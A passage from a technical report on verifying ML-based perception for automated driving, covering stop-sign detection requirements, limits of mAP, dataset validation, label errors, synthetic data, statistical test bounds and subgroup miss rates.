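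Crowded scenes make up about 4% of the total but contribute almost 90% of the calculated risk, mainly because the test data contained only 67 such frames. The detector missed 4.5% in these scenes, slightly better than elsewhere, but the small sample raised the upper bound on the miss rate to 11%. Assuming a stopped car at every junction and junctions 500 metres apart, the upper bound on the overall crash rate is one per 5,000 kilometres. That is far too high for a real car, and the easiest way to lower it would be to collect more frames of crowded streets.

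A better requirement for stop signs would set a target per sign. For example, it might require the detector to report all but one in 20,000 signs in at least five frames before the car is 55 metres away, the distance it needs for a gentle stop from 50 km/h. Hawkins says that the system architect can specify how many detections each sign needs, but SR1 doesn't include that number. Reading SR1's 95% as a limit for every individual sign would also exclude the bad case, though that reading isn't stated in the text.

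### Does a mean average precision of 0.90 imply the requirements?

Developers cannot train a network on SR1 to SR3 directly, so Hawkins translates them into a machine-learning requirement, MLR1, which sets a minimum mean average precision (mAP) of 0.90 for detecting a stop sign.

To calculate this metric, a tester first compares each box the detector draws with the correct box. Their intersection over union (IoU) is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. A detection counts as correct if it has the right label and its IoU reaches a chosen threshold, often 0.5. Precision is then the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds. Each detection carries a confidence score, and accepting lower scores raises recall but usually costs precision. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve,

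AP = ∫₀¹ P(r) dr,

where P(r) is the precision at recall r. The mean over all classes of object is the mAP. For stop signs alone, the two are the same.

Hawkins regards the mAP as a weighted combination of the three safety requirements, and says the developer still has to justify the threshold against them. A few counterexamples suggest that the developer could not justify a threshold of 0.90.

A detector that finds 90% of the signs and never raises a false alarm has an average precision of 0.90. It meets MLR1 but misses twice as many frames as SR1 allows. Average precision also covers every confidence threshold, but the car uses only one. If that threshold is set too high, the car misses more signs than one would expect from the score.

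How much false alarms lower average precision depends on the mix of frames in the test set. Suppose the set has 1,000 frames with a sign and 100 without. The detector finds 950 of the signs and reports a sign in 5 of the empty frames. Its average precision stays above 0.90, but it raises a false alarm in 5% of empty frames, five times what the stricter reading of SR2 permits. On a real road, where nearly all frames are empty, most of its reports could be false.

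mAP is weakest as evidence of accurate position. For a sign 75 centimetres wide, an IoU of 0.5 limits sideways error to about 25 centimetres if the box has the right size, but the error in distance can be much larger. If the software infers distance from the size of the box, a box with half the correct area can still reach an IoU of 0.5, and a sign 80 metres away then appears to be 113 metres away. Keeping the error within 1.2 metres at that range would take an IoU of about 0.97, which on a sign ten pixels wide means getting the box's width right to about a seventh of a pixel. SR3 therefore needs another source of distance, such as lidar or a map, and the camera network's mAP cannot show that the distance is accurate.

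As a check on this point, Hawkins asks the developer to show that a detection whose overlap is too poor to count as correct in the mAP also violates the distance requirement. But the argument depends on the converse, that every detection violating the distance requirement also fails the overlap test.

A second requirement, MLR2, extends the 0.90 threshold to varying rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and to obscured or damaged signs. It should apply to each condition separately, because the average could meet the threshold even if the score in dense fog were much lower. Whether the datasets contain enough examples of each condition is a separate question.

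Developers can still reasonably use mAP to compare candidate networks during training. For the safety requirements, the tester can measure missed signs, false alarms per empty frame and position error separately, at the confidence threshold the car will use.

### A 2022 model of motorway collisions

The BSI case works down from the vehicle to the component. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, Intel and Mobileye, 2022) presents a model that works in both directions. MTBF stands for mean time between failures, where a failure is a collision with severe or fatal injuries. The model multiplies the rate of perception errors by the probability of being in a situation where an error would cause a collision.

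The situations came from HighD, 150 hours of traffic that drones filmed above German motorways. A situation counted as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking, or if the car would reach it in under five seconds. Weighted over three speed ranges, situations were dangerous 19.9% of the time. (The paper's text gives 0.176, but its table gives 0.199, and the published targets match the table.) To achieve one million hours between failures, the detector may therefore make at most 10⁻⁶ / 0.199 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe misses per hour, which the paper rounds to a requirement of less than 10⁻⁵. Human drivers on German motorways had one severe accident per 130,000 hours in 2019, so the target of one million hours is about eight times better.

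Five misses per million hours is one in 200,000 hours. Since a fifth of misses are dangerous, the component target is only five times easier to demonstrate than the vehicle target. By the rule of three, which divides three by the target rate, demonstrating it would take 600,000 hours of recordings without a severe miss. The decomposition greatly reduces the hours of recordings needed when dangerous encounters are rare, as in the example with obstacles on the road, but such encounters are not rare on a busy motorway.

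When Oboril and colleagues tried the model on a lidar detector from academic research, it predicted a collision every 0.4 hours. They had found 17 frames with severe misses in 1.4 hours of data, assuming the worst about the speed of the vehicle ahead. But those frames belonged to only three separate misses. Counting misses instead of frames gives a collision about every 2.3 hours, almost six times as long. They acknowledge that the model ignores how long an error lasts. It also treats errors as independent of the traffic situation, although rain can both hide a car from the detector and make its driver brake.

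### Metrics that weight errors by their effect on driving

More recent work has focused on the errors themselves, because common metrics treat a missed car in the next street the same as a missed car directly ahead. Salay and colleagues had already proposed counting only the errors that can lead to a specific hazard. In the stopped-car case, only a failure to detect the car ahead counted.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how badly a detector misplaces an object. Its measure checks whether the predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car, and whether the near side of the box is no farther away than the near side of the object. Placing a truck two metres too far away may leave the car too little distance to brake, which is worse than the somewhat less comfortable ride that results from placing it two metres too close. The paper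 combines this measure with the detection score of nuScenes, a public driving dataset.

In an earlier study, the group measured how well several metrics correlated with collision rate in closed-loop simulation, where the car's own actions change what it meets next. The correlation was 0.699 for mAP, 0.806 for the ordinary nuScenes score and 0.925 for the combined score. The squared correlations imply that mAP accounts for about half of the variation in collision rate and the combined score for about 86%. The designers made this comparison themselves, in simulation, so it needs repeating elsewhere. It is still direct evidence that a better mAP need not mean a safer car, and the newer benchmark, which covers nine detectors, supports the same conclusion. The group also changed the training of an end-to-end driving model to give more weight to errors on the near side of objects, which reduced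 its collision rate by nearly 30%.

Other proposals weight different factors. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) uses an object's speed, orientation, distance and size, and the damage a collision could do. *EPSM* (2025) scores object and lane detection together, because an error in one can make an error in the other more dangerous. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) keeps average precision but rejects any detection that overestimates the distance to an object's nearest surface by more than a set margin.

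One can also run the planner on the detected objects, then on the real ones, and measure how much its trajectory changes. This comes closest to measuring what matters, but the score depends on the planner, so a new planner could change the score of an unchanged detector. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* argues that such a score has no physical meaning for an individual error, and instead calculates how hard the car would have to brake or steer because of that error.

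A metric that correlates well with collisions helps a developer choose between two detectors. To determine how good the chosen one has to be, the developer also needs the encounter rate and the tolerable risk. For a stop-sign detector, the useful metric is the share of signs it has not reliably reported by the time the car must begin to brake.

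## Validating the training and test data

Any estimate of how many stop signs a detector misses depends on a finite set of images and the labels people gave them. If the set contains no signs in fog, the estimate does not apply in fog. If an annotator overlooked a sign, the test will not count a miss when the detector overlooks it too, and it will count a correct detection as a false alarm. Errors in the training images can make the detector fail on the road, and a test whose images also contain errors may not reveal those failures.

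### The dataset lifecycle

For this reason, ISO devotes Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 to data and includes a reference lifecycle for datasets. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), from a team at the chip maker Qualcomm, describes the lifecycle as a V, like the one for software.

| Step | What the team does | Example for a stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Derives dataset requirements from the safety requirements and the ODD | Include stop signs in fog at up to 80 metres |
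| Design | Chooses sensors, places and labelling rules, and plans how to divide the data | Record in twelve towns and reserve three for testing |
| Implementation | Collects, generates and labels the data | Drive the routes and draw a box around each sign |
| Verification | Checks the data against the written requirements | Count the foggy images and recheck a sample of boxes |
| Validation | Checks that data meeting the requirements suit their intended use | Compare conditions in the data with those on the car's future roads |
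| Maintenance | Updates the data when requirements, roads or sensors change | Record new images after a change of camera |

Safety analysis accompanies the first three steps. It looks for dataset insufficiencies, which are shortcomings in the data that could make the component violate a safety requirement. Abbaspour and colleagues discuss four methods:

- A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the planned data, which leads to questions such as what happens if there are no night images.
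- Fault tree analysis starts from a failure, such as a missed sign, and works back to possible causes in the data.
- Failure mode and effects analysis works forwards, for example from an annotator who skips half-covered signs to the effect on the car.
- System-theoretic process analysis examines the decisions that control the process, such as retraining on data whose mix has changed.

ISO/PAS 8800 requires traceability between dataset requirements and safety requirements. If the required detection range rises from 80 to 100 metres, for example, the team can trace which images it has to collect again.

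The difference between verification and validation matters for data too. One requirement from Abbaspour and colleagues is for at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A set of 11,000 images with 9,500 annotated rightly fails, but 10,000 annotated images of an empty motorway in sunshine would pass. Another requirement allows annotators to include pedestrians who are up to 70% hidden, and in its test cases 70.0% passes and 70.1% fails. Such boundary tests suit a timer in ordinary software, but nobody can judge to a tenth of a percent how much of a pedestrian is hidden in a photograph. It would be more useful to state how annotators estimate the hidden share and how far two of them may disagree.

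### Relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness in the BSI case

ISO/PAS 8800 names nine safety properties of datasets. Hawkins uses four criteria in the BSI case. Relevance is how well the data represent the car's surroundings and sensors. Accuracy is how correct the labels and bounding boxes are. Balance concerns the number of samples of each class, and completeness concerns the range of conditions in which each class appears.

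The car in this case will drive in the UK, but the data consist of about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign. Hawkins gives a justification for each data requirement. He intends the case to illustrate a single pass through the process, so gaps are expected, but a real project would have to close them.

The first requirement, relevance, is that the images represent those from the car's own camera. They came from a different camera, which Hawkins accepts because its performance is comparable and its resolution identical. This justification is weak because two cameras with the same resolution can differ in lens, noise and colour processing. It also leaves out the camera's position on the car, which his footnote to the requirement mentions. Abrecht and colleagues call such differences domain mismatch, and warn that a mismatch in the test data prevents an accurate estimate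 of performance on the road. A team could check whether the cameras are comparable by photographing a few hundred signs with both and comparing the miss rates.

The second requirement allows only signs found on UK roads, so the team removed the German signs that do not apply there. This works for stop signs, which look the same in both countries. But the data still lacks some British signs, and the surroundings are still German. In Britain, most signs stand on the other side of the road because traffic drives on the left.

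The collection's size and 43 classes match those of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public dataset, although Hawkins does not name his source. Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) explain in *Synset Signset Germany* that recognition datasets of this type contain images cropped to roughly the size of the sign. If GTSRB is the source, the images can be used to test whether a network distinguishes a stop sign from a speed limit sign, but not whether it finds the sign in a whole street scene, which SR1 requires.

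**Accuracy.** Each bounding box must contain the entire sign, even if something covers part of it. The team trained its annotators and checked random samples of their work. This is the right kind of evidence and the strongest in the case, but the sample size and error rate need to be reported. If a random sample of 300 boxes contained no errors, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all boxes are wrong. The requirement also has two gaps, because it would allow a box around the whole image and a dataset in which half the signs have no box.

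The balance requirement calls for an equal number of samples of every sign in the UK's 2016 regulations. Warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife were too rare, so the team merged them into one class. It also discarded surplus speed-limit signs. Merging is reasonable if the car responds to all the merged signs in the same way, but merging "stop" with "give way" would be dangerous. The team should also keep the original labels, because a good average for the merged class could hide a sign that the detector nearly always misses. The requirement as written is still unmet, because the UK regulations define far more than 43 signs.

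**Completeness.** The data must include every viable combination of the features in the BSI table of operating conditions. The team found too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare. This is the weakest justification, because checking for a shortage in one value of one feature doesn't show that the data covers the required combinations.

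### Covering combinations of conditions

The BSI table has four levels each of rain, fog and glare angle, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 for all 43 classes, which is more than the number of images. Even a single class, such as stop signs, would not have enough images to cover every combination, because the average class has only about 1,200.

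One image per combination would also be too few to measure how often the detector misses signs. Showing with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10% of signs in one combination requires about 30 images without a miss. All 1,728 combinations would therefore require 51,840 images of stop signs, about as many as the whole collection contains for all signs.

Combinatorial testing, a method from conventional software, requires every pair of values, such as heavy rain with darkness, to appear in at least one image, rather than every full combination. The three features with four levels give 3 × 16 pairs of values among themselves, the three with three levels give 3 × 9, and pairs across the two groups add 9 × 12, for a total of 183. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) defines a general measure, *t*-way coverage,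 as the share of valid combinations of *t* values that appear in a dataset.

One image contains 15 pairs, so a few images can cover many pairs. In an example from *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), 9 of 34 valid test cases cover every pair. The following table gives the equivalent figures for the BSI features, assuming the team can choose its images freely.

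| Required coverage | Combinations of values | Images needed | With 30 images of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 183 | About 20 | About 600 |
| Every triple | 847 | 64 | 1,920 |
| All six features | 1,728 | 1,728 | 51,840 |

Pairwise coverage does not guarantee that a test set includes every combination of three or more features. The set could contain half-covered signs in fog, half-covered signs in the dark and foggy scenes in the dark, but no half-covered sign in both fog and darkness. In conventional software this is often acceptable because, as *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) notes, most failures involve only a few parameters. This reasoning is weaker for a neural network because fog, darkness and partial covering each remove some visible detail, and a detector that copes with any two may fail with all three.

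The evidence from machine learning is limited. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) found that test error correlated with the share of combinations missing from the training set. Much of this work used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, which are very different from street scenes.

By these figures, covering triples takes only about three times as many images as covering pairs, so a team that could stage every scene should cover triples. In practice, teams cannot arrange for heavy fog, low light and a damaged sign to occur together, so coverage is limited by how hard particular combinations are to obtain.

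A reasonable first step in choosing combinations is to remove the impossible ones. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) groups parameters where possible, then removes combinations using constraints derived from known physical relationships. If "glare" means glare from the sun, it cannot occur in the dark, which removes 432 of the 1,728 combinations. Those combinations have to stay if "glare" also covers headlights, so the team must record what it means by each feature.

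The team can then require all remaining pairs and add the larger combinations that experts have reason to consider dangerous. Hawkins does this for his verification data, for example by adding images of obscured signs in fog and low light. For every combination still missing, the justification should estimate how often it occurs and what a missed sign would cause. If the risk is too high and the team can't obtain the images, the remaining option is to exclude those conditions from the ODD.

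The choice of levels also needs justification. The highest level of obscuration in the BSI table is 50%, so a dataset could cover every combination in the table without containing any sign that is three-quarters hidden.

Aviation has a similar approach. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency anticipates pairwise coverage of operating parameters. The agency also expects the data to be representative, meaning that conditions occur in the expected proportions.

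### Why test data need not be balanced

Hawkins divides the images into development data for training, internal test data for choosing among candidate models, and verification data for the final check. Machine-learning engineers often call the data they use for tuning the "validation set", but this is unrelated to safety validation. People who took no part in development create the verification data, because a developer who forgot to include signs behind scaffolding in the training images would probably leave them out of the verification images too.

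Balancing the training data helps because a network trained on few examples of a sign may learn to ignore it, but balancing the test data distorts the measured miss rate. Suppose a detector misses 1% of signs in clear weather and 10% in heavy fog, and 2% of the signs the car meets are in heavy fog. A test set with equal numbers of both would give a miss rate of 5.5%, while the rate on the road would be about 1.2%. The team should still add foggy images to the test set, because a natural sample would contain too few. It can add as many as it likes, provided it calculates the miss rate for each condition separately and weights it by how often that condition occurs on the road.

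Stefani and colleagues measure how far a dataset departs from the expected proportions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

where P(x) is the expected share of condition x and Q(x) its share in the data. They regard values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure. For the expected shares, they prefer real-world data, then reference simulations, then physically motivated assumptions, and finally expert judgement.

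Suppose 80% of driving takes place without rain, 12% in light rain, 6% in medium rain and 2% in heavy rain. A dataset with equal shares of all four scores 0.71 for representativeness, where lower is better, and fails. Another dataset has 82% driving without rain, the same shares of light and medium rain as before, and no heavy rain. Stefani and colleagues replace the zero with one in a million to keep the result finite, but the dataset still scores only 0.18, which is "moderate" on their scale. Because a dataset can score well for representativeness while missing a condition entirely, they also check completeness.

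### Leakage between datasets

Test results are also misleading if information from the test set has leaked into training. This can easily happen by accident with video. If a camera took 30 pictures of each sign as the car approached, and the team set aside a random fifth of all the pictures for testing, 99.9% of the signs would appear in both sets. Hawkins sets aside 20% of the images in each class but does not state whether pictures of the same sign are kept in the same set.

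Training and test data can overlap without sharing any images if both include images of the same places. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIMv1, a standard benchmark for models that plan a trajectory directly from sensor data, lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They divided the same data by area, which reduced the overlap to 0.2%, and trained each model once on the original division and once on the new one. They then tested both versions on 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set, although the original training set often included the same places from other drives.

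The three models that use sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, in places absent from their training data. A model without sensors scored 1.5 points lower. For DiffusionDrive, one of the three, the gap was 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed in the same direction and 0.7 points elsewhere, and the share of scenes with a score of zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%. Models trained on the original division of the data could draw roads that were outside every camera's view, so they must have memorised them.

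An earlier study removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop in performance, but its test scenes were partly computer-generated. When Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with recorded scenes, two models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in other cities. This is strong evidence of memorisation in tests on recorded images, but whether the effect persists in re-rendered scenes is still unknown. A stop-sign detector could likewise learn to recognise a junction instead of the sign.

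The remedy is to split the data by place and by drive. Abrecht and colleagues cite Cityscapes, a street dataset that assigns each city to only one set. Teams can also search for near-duplicates with perceptual hashing, which gives similar images similar fingerprints. This works for neighbouring video frames, but GPS positions are better for finding the same junction in another season.

Developers can also leak information from the test data into the system. If they keep testing new versions on the same images, they gradually select the version that happens to suit those images. A final test set that developers never receive prevents this.

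### Finding and measuring label errors

Even widely used driving datasets contain many label errors. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers relabel four public datasets. The workers drew a box around every possible object, and at least eleven people then judged what each box contained. Experts also searched samples of the images for objects missing from the labels.

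In KITTI, a German driving dataset, the original labels missed 41.5% (±1.3 percentage points) of the visible objects. In Cityscapes, they missed 11.1% (±0.6). Even the new labels missed 11.6% in KITTI and 3.8% in Cityscapes.

These figures depend heavily on which objects count. The KITTI figure includes regions that the original annotators marked as "don't care". Penquitt and colleagues also counted only objects that were at least 40 pixels high and on which the annotators largely agreed. The percentages below are relative to the number of original labels.

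| Dataset and count | Missing boxes | Misplaced boxes | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, all objects | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| KITTI, strict count | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes, all objects | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Cityscapes, strict count | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

The strict count would be wrong for the BSI detector. If a stop sign is ten pixels wide at 80 metres, it reaches 40 pixels only at 20 metres, so the count would leave out most of the range that SR1 covers. A team should decide which signs matter before counting errors.

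Label errors can change a test result substantially. A detector from the YOLO family, which the BSI case also uses, had a mean average precision of 74.7% on KITTI with the original labels and 26.7% with the new ones. On Cityscapes, its score rose from 38.1% to 44.4%. The ranking of the detectors stayed largely the same, so imperfect labels may be good enough for choosing a model but not for claiming that it meets a fixed threshold.

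Automatic tools find only some of the errors. Penquitt and colleagues tested three specialised methods, and all did worse than reviewing a detector's detections that match no label, starting with the most confident. At its best setting, this simpler method found 62% of the errors in KITTI, with 43% of its alarms false, and 44% of those in Cityscapes, with 72% false. The group's earlier *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) warns that careless correction can add more errors than it removes. *AutoVDC* (2025) used a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, and found 39 definite errors in KITTI test data, including vans labelled as cars and boxes around objects hidden from the camera.

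Such tools help decide which images to check first, but they cannot measure the error rate, because a sign that both the annotator and the tool missed is not counted. To measure it, experts have to relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels. Any later calculation of a failure bound must include the resulting error rate.

### When synthetic images can fill a gap

Training on synthetic images carries a limited risk, because a test on real images will show whether they helped. *FrozenDrive* (2026) reports that adding generated rain and night scenes to normal-weather training data improved perception and planning in those conditions. However, *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) explains that detectors trained on synthetic images often do much worse on real ones because objects, backgrounds and sensor characteristics differ.

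Unrealistic images in a test set directly distort the result. If the artificial rain is easier to see through than real rain, the measured miss rate will be too low. The team therefore has to show that the images are relevant before relying on them.

One check on synthetic images is whether they look realistic. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) added fog, rain, snow and night to 40 clear-day photographs and had three vision-language models judge the results. The models accepted 95% of the images from the best generative editor but only 26% from the best rule-based tool. Rule-based tools did better on fog, with acceptance rates of 62% and 64%. These results give some support to the BSI case's use of mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain, but the study did not test glare.

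The generative editors had a different weakness, which was that they altered the content of the scene. For two of the better editors, this was the judges' only objection to 74% and 67% of the images they rejected. This is serious for a stop-sign test because the label becomes wrong if the editor removes or redraws the sign. Hawkins checks a random sample of generated images, but a team should check every test image to confirm that the sign is still there and in the same place.

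Automated judges are not reliable enough to settle the question. The strictest of the three accepted 99% of real bad-weather images but only 44% of the edited ones, so it may have detected flaws that the others missed. Ruck and colleagues did not compare the judges' verdicts with human judgement, and they trust the verdicts more for ranking methods than as absolute scores.

A more direct check is whether the detector performs equally well on real and synthetic images of the same condition. In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) darkened real photographs of people using a physical model of the camera's noise. They then compared the detector's scores on these images with its scores on real dark photographs, matching the people for brightness and size. The scores were similar on most measures, while darkening without the noise model gave less realistic results.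 The scores differed when the test required very precise boxes, possibly because the synthetic images kept the labels of the bright originals, which were better than those of the real dark photographs.

Tests on the synthetic images also revealed a weakness that tests on the real images had missed. In the real test set, the detector seemed to work equally well at every light level, but the set contained fewer than 100 people in very dark conditions. When Pais and colleagues darkened images of 500 well-lit people step by step, mean average precision fell from 30% to 10% or less, and the detector found nobody in the darkest images. They did not raise the camera's sensitivity to compensate, as a real camera might, so the detector could fail at a different light level on the road.

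Filling some gaps in the data requires a better image generator, not just more images. *Synset Signset Germany* provides 500 computer-generated images for each of 211 German sign classes, with realistic dirt and wear. It also records the settings used for every image, so a tester can see how changing one setting affects the result. But the generator does not simulate retroreflection, the property that makes a sign look bright in a car's headlights. The dataset therefore cannot show how well a detector finds stop signs lit by headlights at night.

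The BSI data has no images of heavy rain, so a team could generate them. To check the generator, it could first generate light and medium rain, for which it has real images, and compare the detector's miss rates on matched signs in the real and synthetic images. If the rates agree, the team has some reason to trust the generator for heavy rain. This is still an extrapolation, so the team should report the synthetic results separately and test them against real images of heavy rain as soon as it has some.

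## Measuring performance on unseen data

A test on held-out images produces a count of failures, such as 12 missed signs in 10,000. The requirement applies to every sign the car will encounter, so the team has to work out which failure probabilities the count rules out.

### From a count to a bound

Suppose the detector is not good enough, and its true probability of missing a sign is at least p. It would then get through n independent test cases without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ at most. If that is below some small α, such as 5%, a detector this bad would rarely do so well, and the team can reject the assumption with confidence 1 − α. Solving for n gives the zero-failure rule:

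(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, so n ≥ ln(1/α) / p.

The second step replaces −ln(1 − p) with p, which is almost the same for small p and slightly overestimates the number of cases needed. At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is about 3, hence the rule of three. Showing that p is below 10⁻⁵ therefore takes about 300,000 independent cases without a failure. At 99.99% confidence, it takes about 920,000.

The 95% means that a detector at the limit or worse has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that a detector that passed is good enough.

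Good detectors can also fail. One with a true miss rate of 10⁻⁶, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of at least one miss in 300,000 cases. A team can allow for this by permitting k misses and using the exact one-sided binomial test, which Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, apply to fatal accidents. The detector passes if

Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ α, summed from j = 0 to k.

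For p = 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence, the team needs 474,000 cases if it permits one miss and 775,000 if it permits three. It has to choose k and n before testing. If it sees one miss in 300,000 cases and then extends the test to 474,000, it has given the detector two chances to pass, and the confidence is no longer 95%.

Labelling test data is expensive. Gottschalk and colleagues put the cost of labelling a frame between €0.78 and €22.50, depending on the detail required, so 300,000 frames would cost between about €230,000 and €6.8 million.

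The standard textbook confidence interval, the Wald interval, is unsuitable here because after a test without misses it puts the miss rate between zero and zero, as if the detector were perfect. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, compared it with several alternatives in simulations and found that its 95% intervals sometimes contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. If a classifier finds 88% of 30 cases, the Wald interval for its recall extends to 99.6%, while the better Wilson interval stops at 95.5%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes from the exact binomial test, always contains the true value at least as often as stated but can be wider than necessary.

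### The basic stop-sign test

Kläs and colleagues require the probability of a missed stop sign to be below 0.002, with a confidence of 0.9999. They assume a test set of 100,000 images, all with stop signs, because an image without one cannot produce a miss. A detector exactly at the limit would miss 200 signs on average. To pass, a detector must miss fewer than 149. (The exact binomial sum would just admit 149 as well.)

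The limit is 149 misses rather than 200 because the required confidence is high. At 95% confidence, the detector could miss 176 and still pass. The developer needs a further margin because a detector with a true miss rate of 0.149% would pass only about half the time. For a 95% chance of passing, the true rate has to be about 0.13% or lower.

The calculation holds only if the images are unseen, representative of German streets and correctly labelled, which the data stage is meant to ensure. The binomial formula also assumes that the images are independent. Kläs and colleagues later tighten the limit to account for label errors and for driving outside the intended area.

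### Twenty frames of the same sign

Suppose the 100,000 images show only 5,000 different signs, in 20 video frames each. Because misses cluster, each further frame of the same sign adds little information. The intraclass correlation ρ measures the clustering. It is 0 if results for the same sign are no more alike than results for different signs, and 1 if all frames of a sign give the same result. With m frames per sign, the effective number of cases is

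n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ).

For an illustrative correlation of 0.8, this is 100,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.8), or about 6,200.

A detector with a miss rate at the limit of 0.002 would miss about 12 of 6,200 independent cases. The probability that it would miss at most one is 0.006%, and the probability that it would miss at most two is 0.04%. The test allows at most a 0.01% chance of passing such a detector, so it now permits only one miss. Each of these cases represents about 16 images, so the number of missed images allowed falls from 148 to about 16.

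Putting n_eff into a binomial formula is a shortcut, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out for tests of language models. A beta-binomial model, in which each sign has its own probability of being missed, is more principled. With the same values, it permits roughly 30 missed images. The shortcut therefore gives a stricter limit here, but both limits are far below 148.

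*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) used 176 simulated drone sequences, made by rendering each of 22 flight paths eight times. For relative acceleration, one of the measured quantities, the correlation within a flight path was 0.826, which reduced the effective sample size from 176 to 26.

Taking fewer frames from each drive only partly removes the correlation between them. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that little correlation remains after a car has driven 10 metres, but they call this assumption ad hoc, and it fits stop signs badly. A car that records one frame every 10 metres as it approaches a half-covered stop sign from 80 metres away would still record eight frames of the same sign.

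It is safer to count each sign once, as detected in time or not. The target must then be a limit on the probability of missing each sign. With 5,000 signs, a limit of 0.002 and a confidence of 0.9999, the test permits no missed signs.

Even then, the signs may not be independent. If the team recorded 125 signs on each of 40 days, signs from the same day share the weather and the state of the camera lens. A correlation of only 0.02 between them would reduce 5,000 signs to about 1,400 effective cases, far fewer than the 4,600 that the zero-failure rule requires. Recording on more days and in more places would remedy this.

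The correlation is hard to estimate when misses are rare, so the team may have to assume a value. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines how doubt about the correlation affects a reliability claim, using road tests of an automated vehicle as one case. In its conservative Bayesian analysis, if the prior suspicion that failures cluster is strong enough, no amount of testing gives any confidence in the bound.

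### Weak groups behind a good average

A detector can meet its limit on average and still be dangerous for some people or in some conditions. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reports in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) that automatic emergency braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall. But Spivey (2024) notes that the reduction in police-reported crashes occurred during the day and not at night. In tests by the motoring organisation AAA, summarised in AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, the share of night-time collisions the systems avoided rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025.

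In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether pedestrian detectors miss some groups of people more often than others. They ran eight published detectors on 8,311 images from four test datasets. Two annotators labelled the age and gender of clearly visible pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall, and one dataset already had skin tone labels. A pedestrian counted as detected if the predicted box had an IoU above 0.5 with the true box. The table gives average miss rates for the eight detectors.

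| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

Every detector missed a much larger share of children than of adults. Faster R-CNN, one of the best, missed 4.5% of adults and 25% of children by day. Children made up only 3% of the labelled pedestrians, so their higher miss rate raises the overall daytime miss rate by less than one percentage point.

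Li and colleagues attribute the gap to size, since children fill fewer pixels and detectors miss small objects more often. This may help explain the gap, but the car still has to detect the child while it has enough distance to brake.

The skin-tone result shows that subgroup figures can be unreliable. An earlier version of the paper reported that detectors missed darker-skinned pedestrians 7.5 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned ones. Two of the eight detectors accounted for almost all of this difference, and it disappears in the revised results. The night-time figure for children is also uncertain because it comes from only 71 children. Faster R-CNN missed 24 of them, or 34%, with a 95% interval from 24% to 45%.

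*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, examined posture instead of age or skin tone. It tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors were worse at finding people with straight elbows or legs close together, and people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road. Hidden knees and ankles reduced detection more than a hidden head did. Cascade R-CNN had the lowest miss rate and the smallest differences between groups. However, the images came from the dataset's training and validation sets, and Cascade R-CNN had been pre-trained on several large datasets. Its lead is evidence of performance on unseen data only if those datasets did not include these images.

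With so many pedestrians, even trivial differences become statistically significant, so Khoshkdahan and colleagues also report an effect size, Cohen's h:

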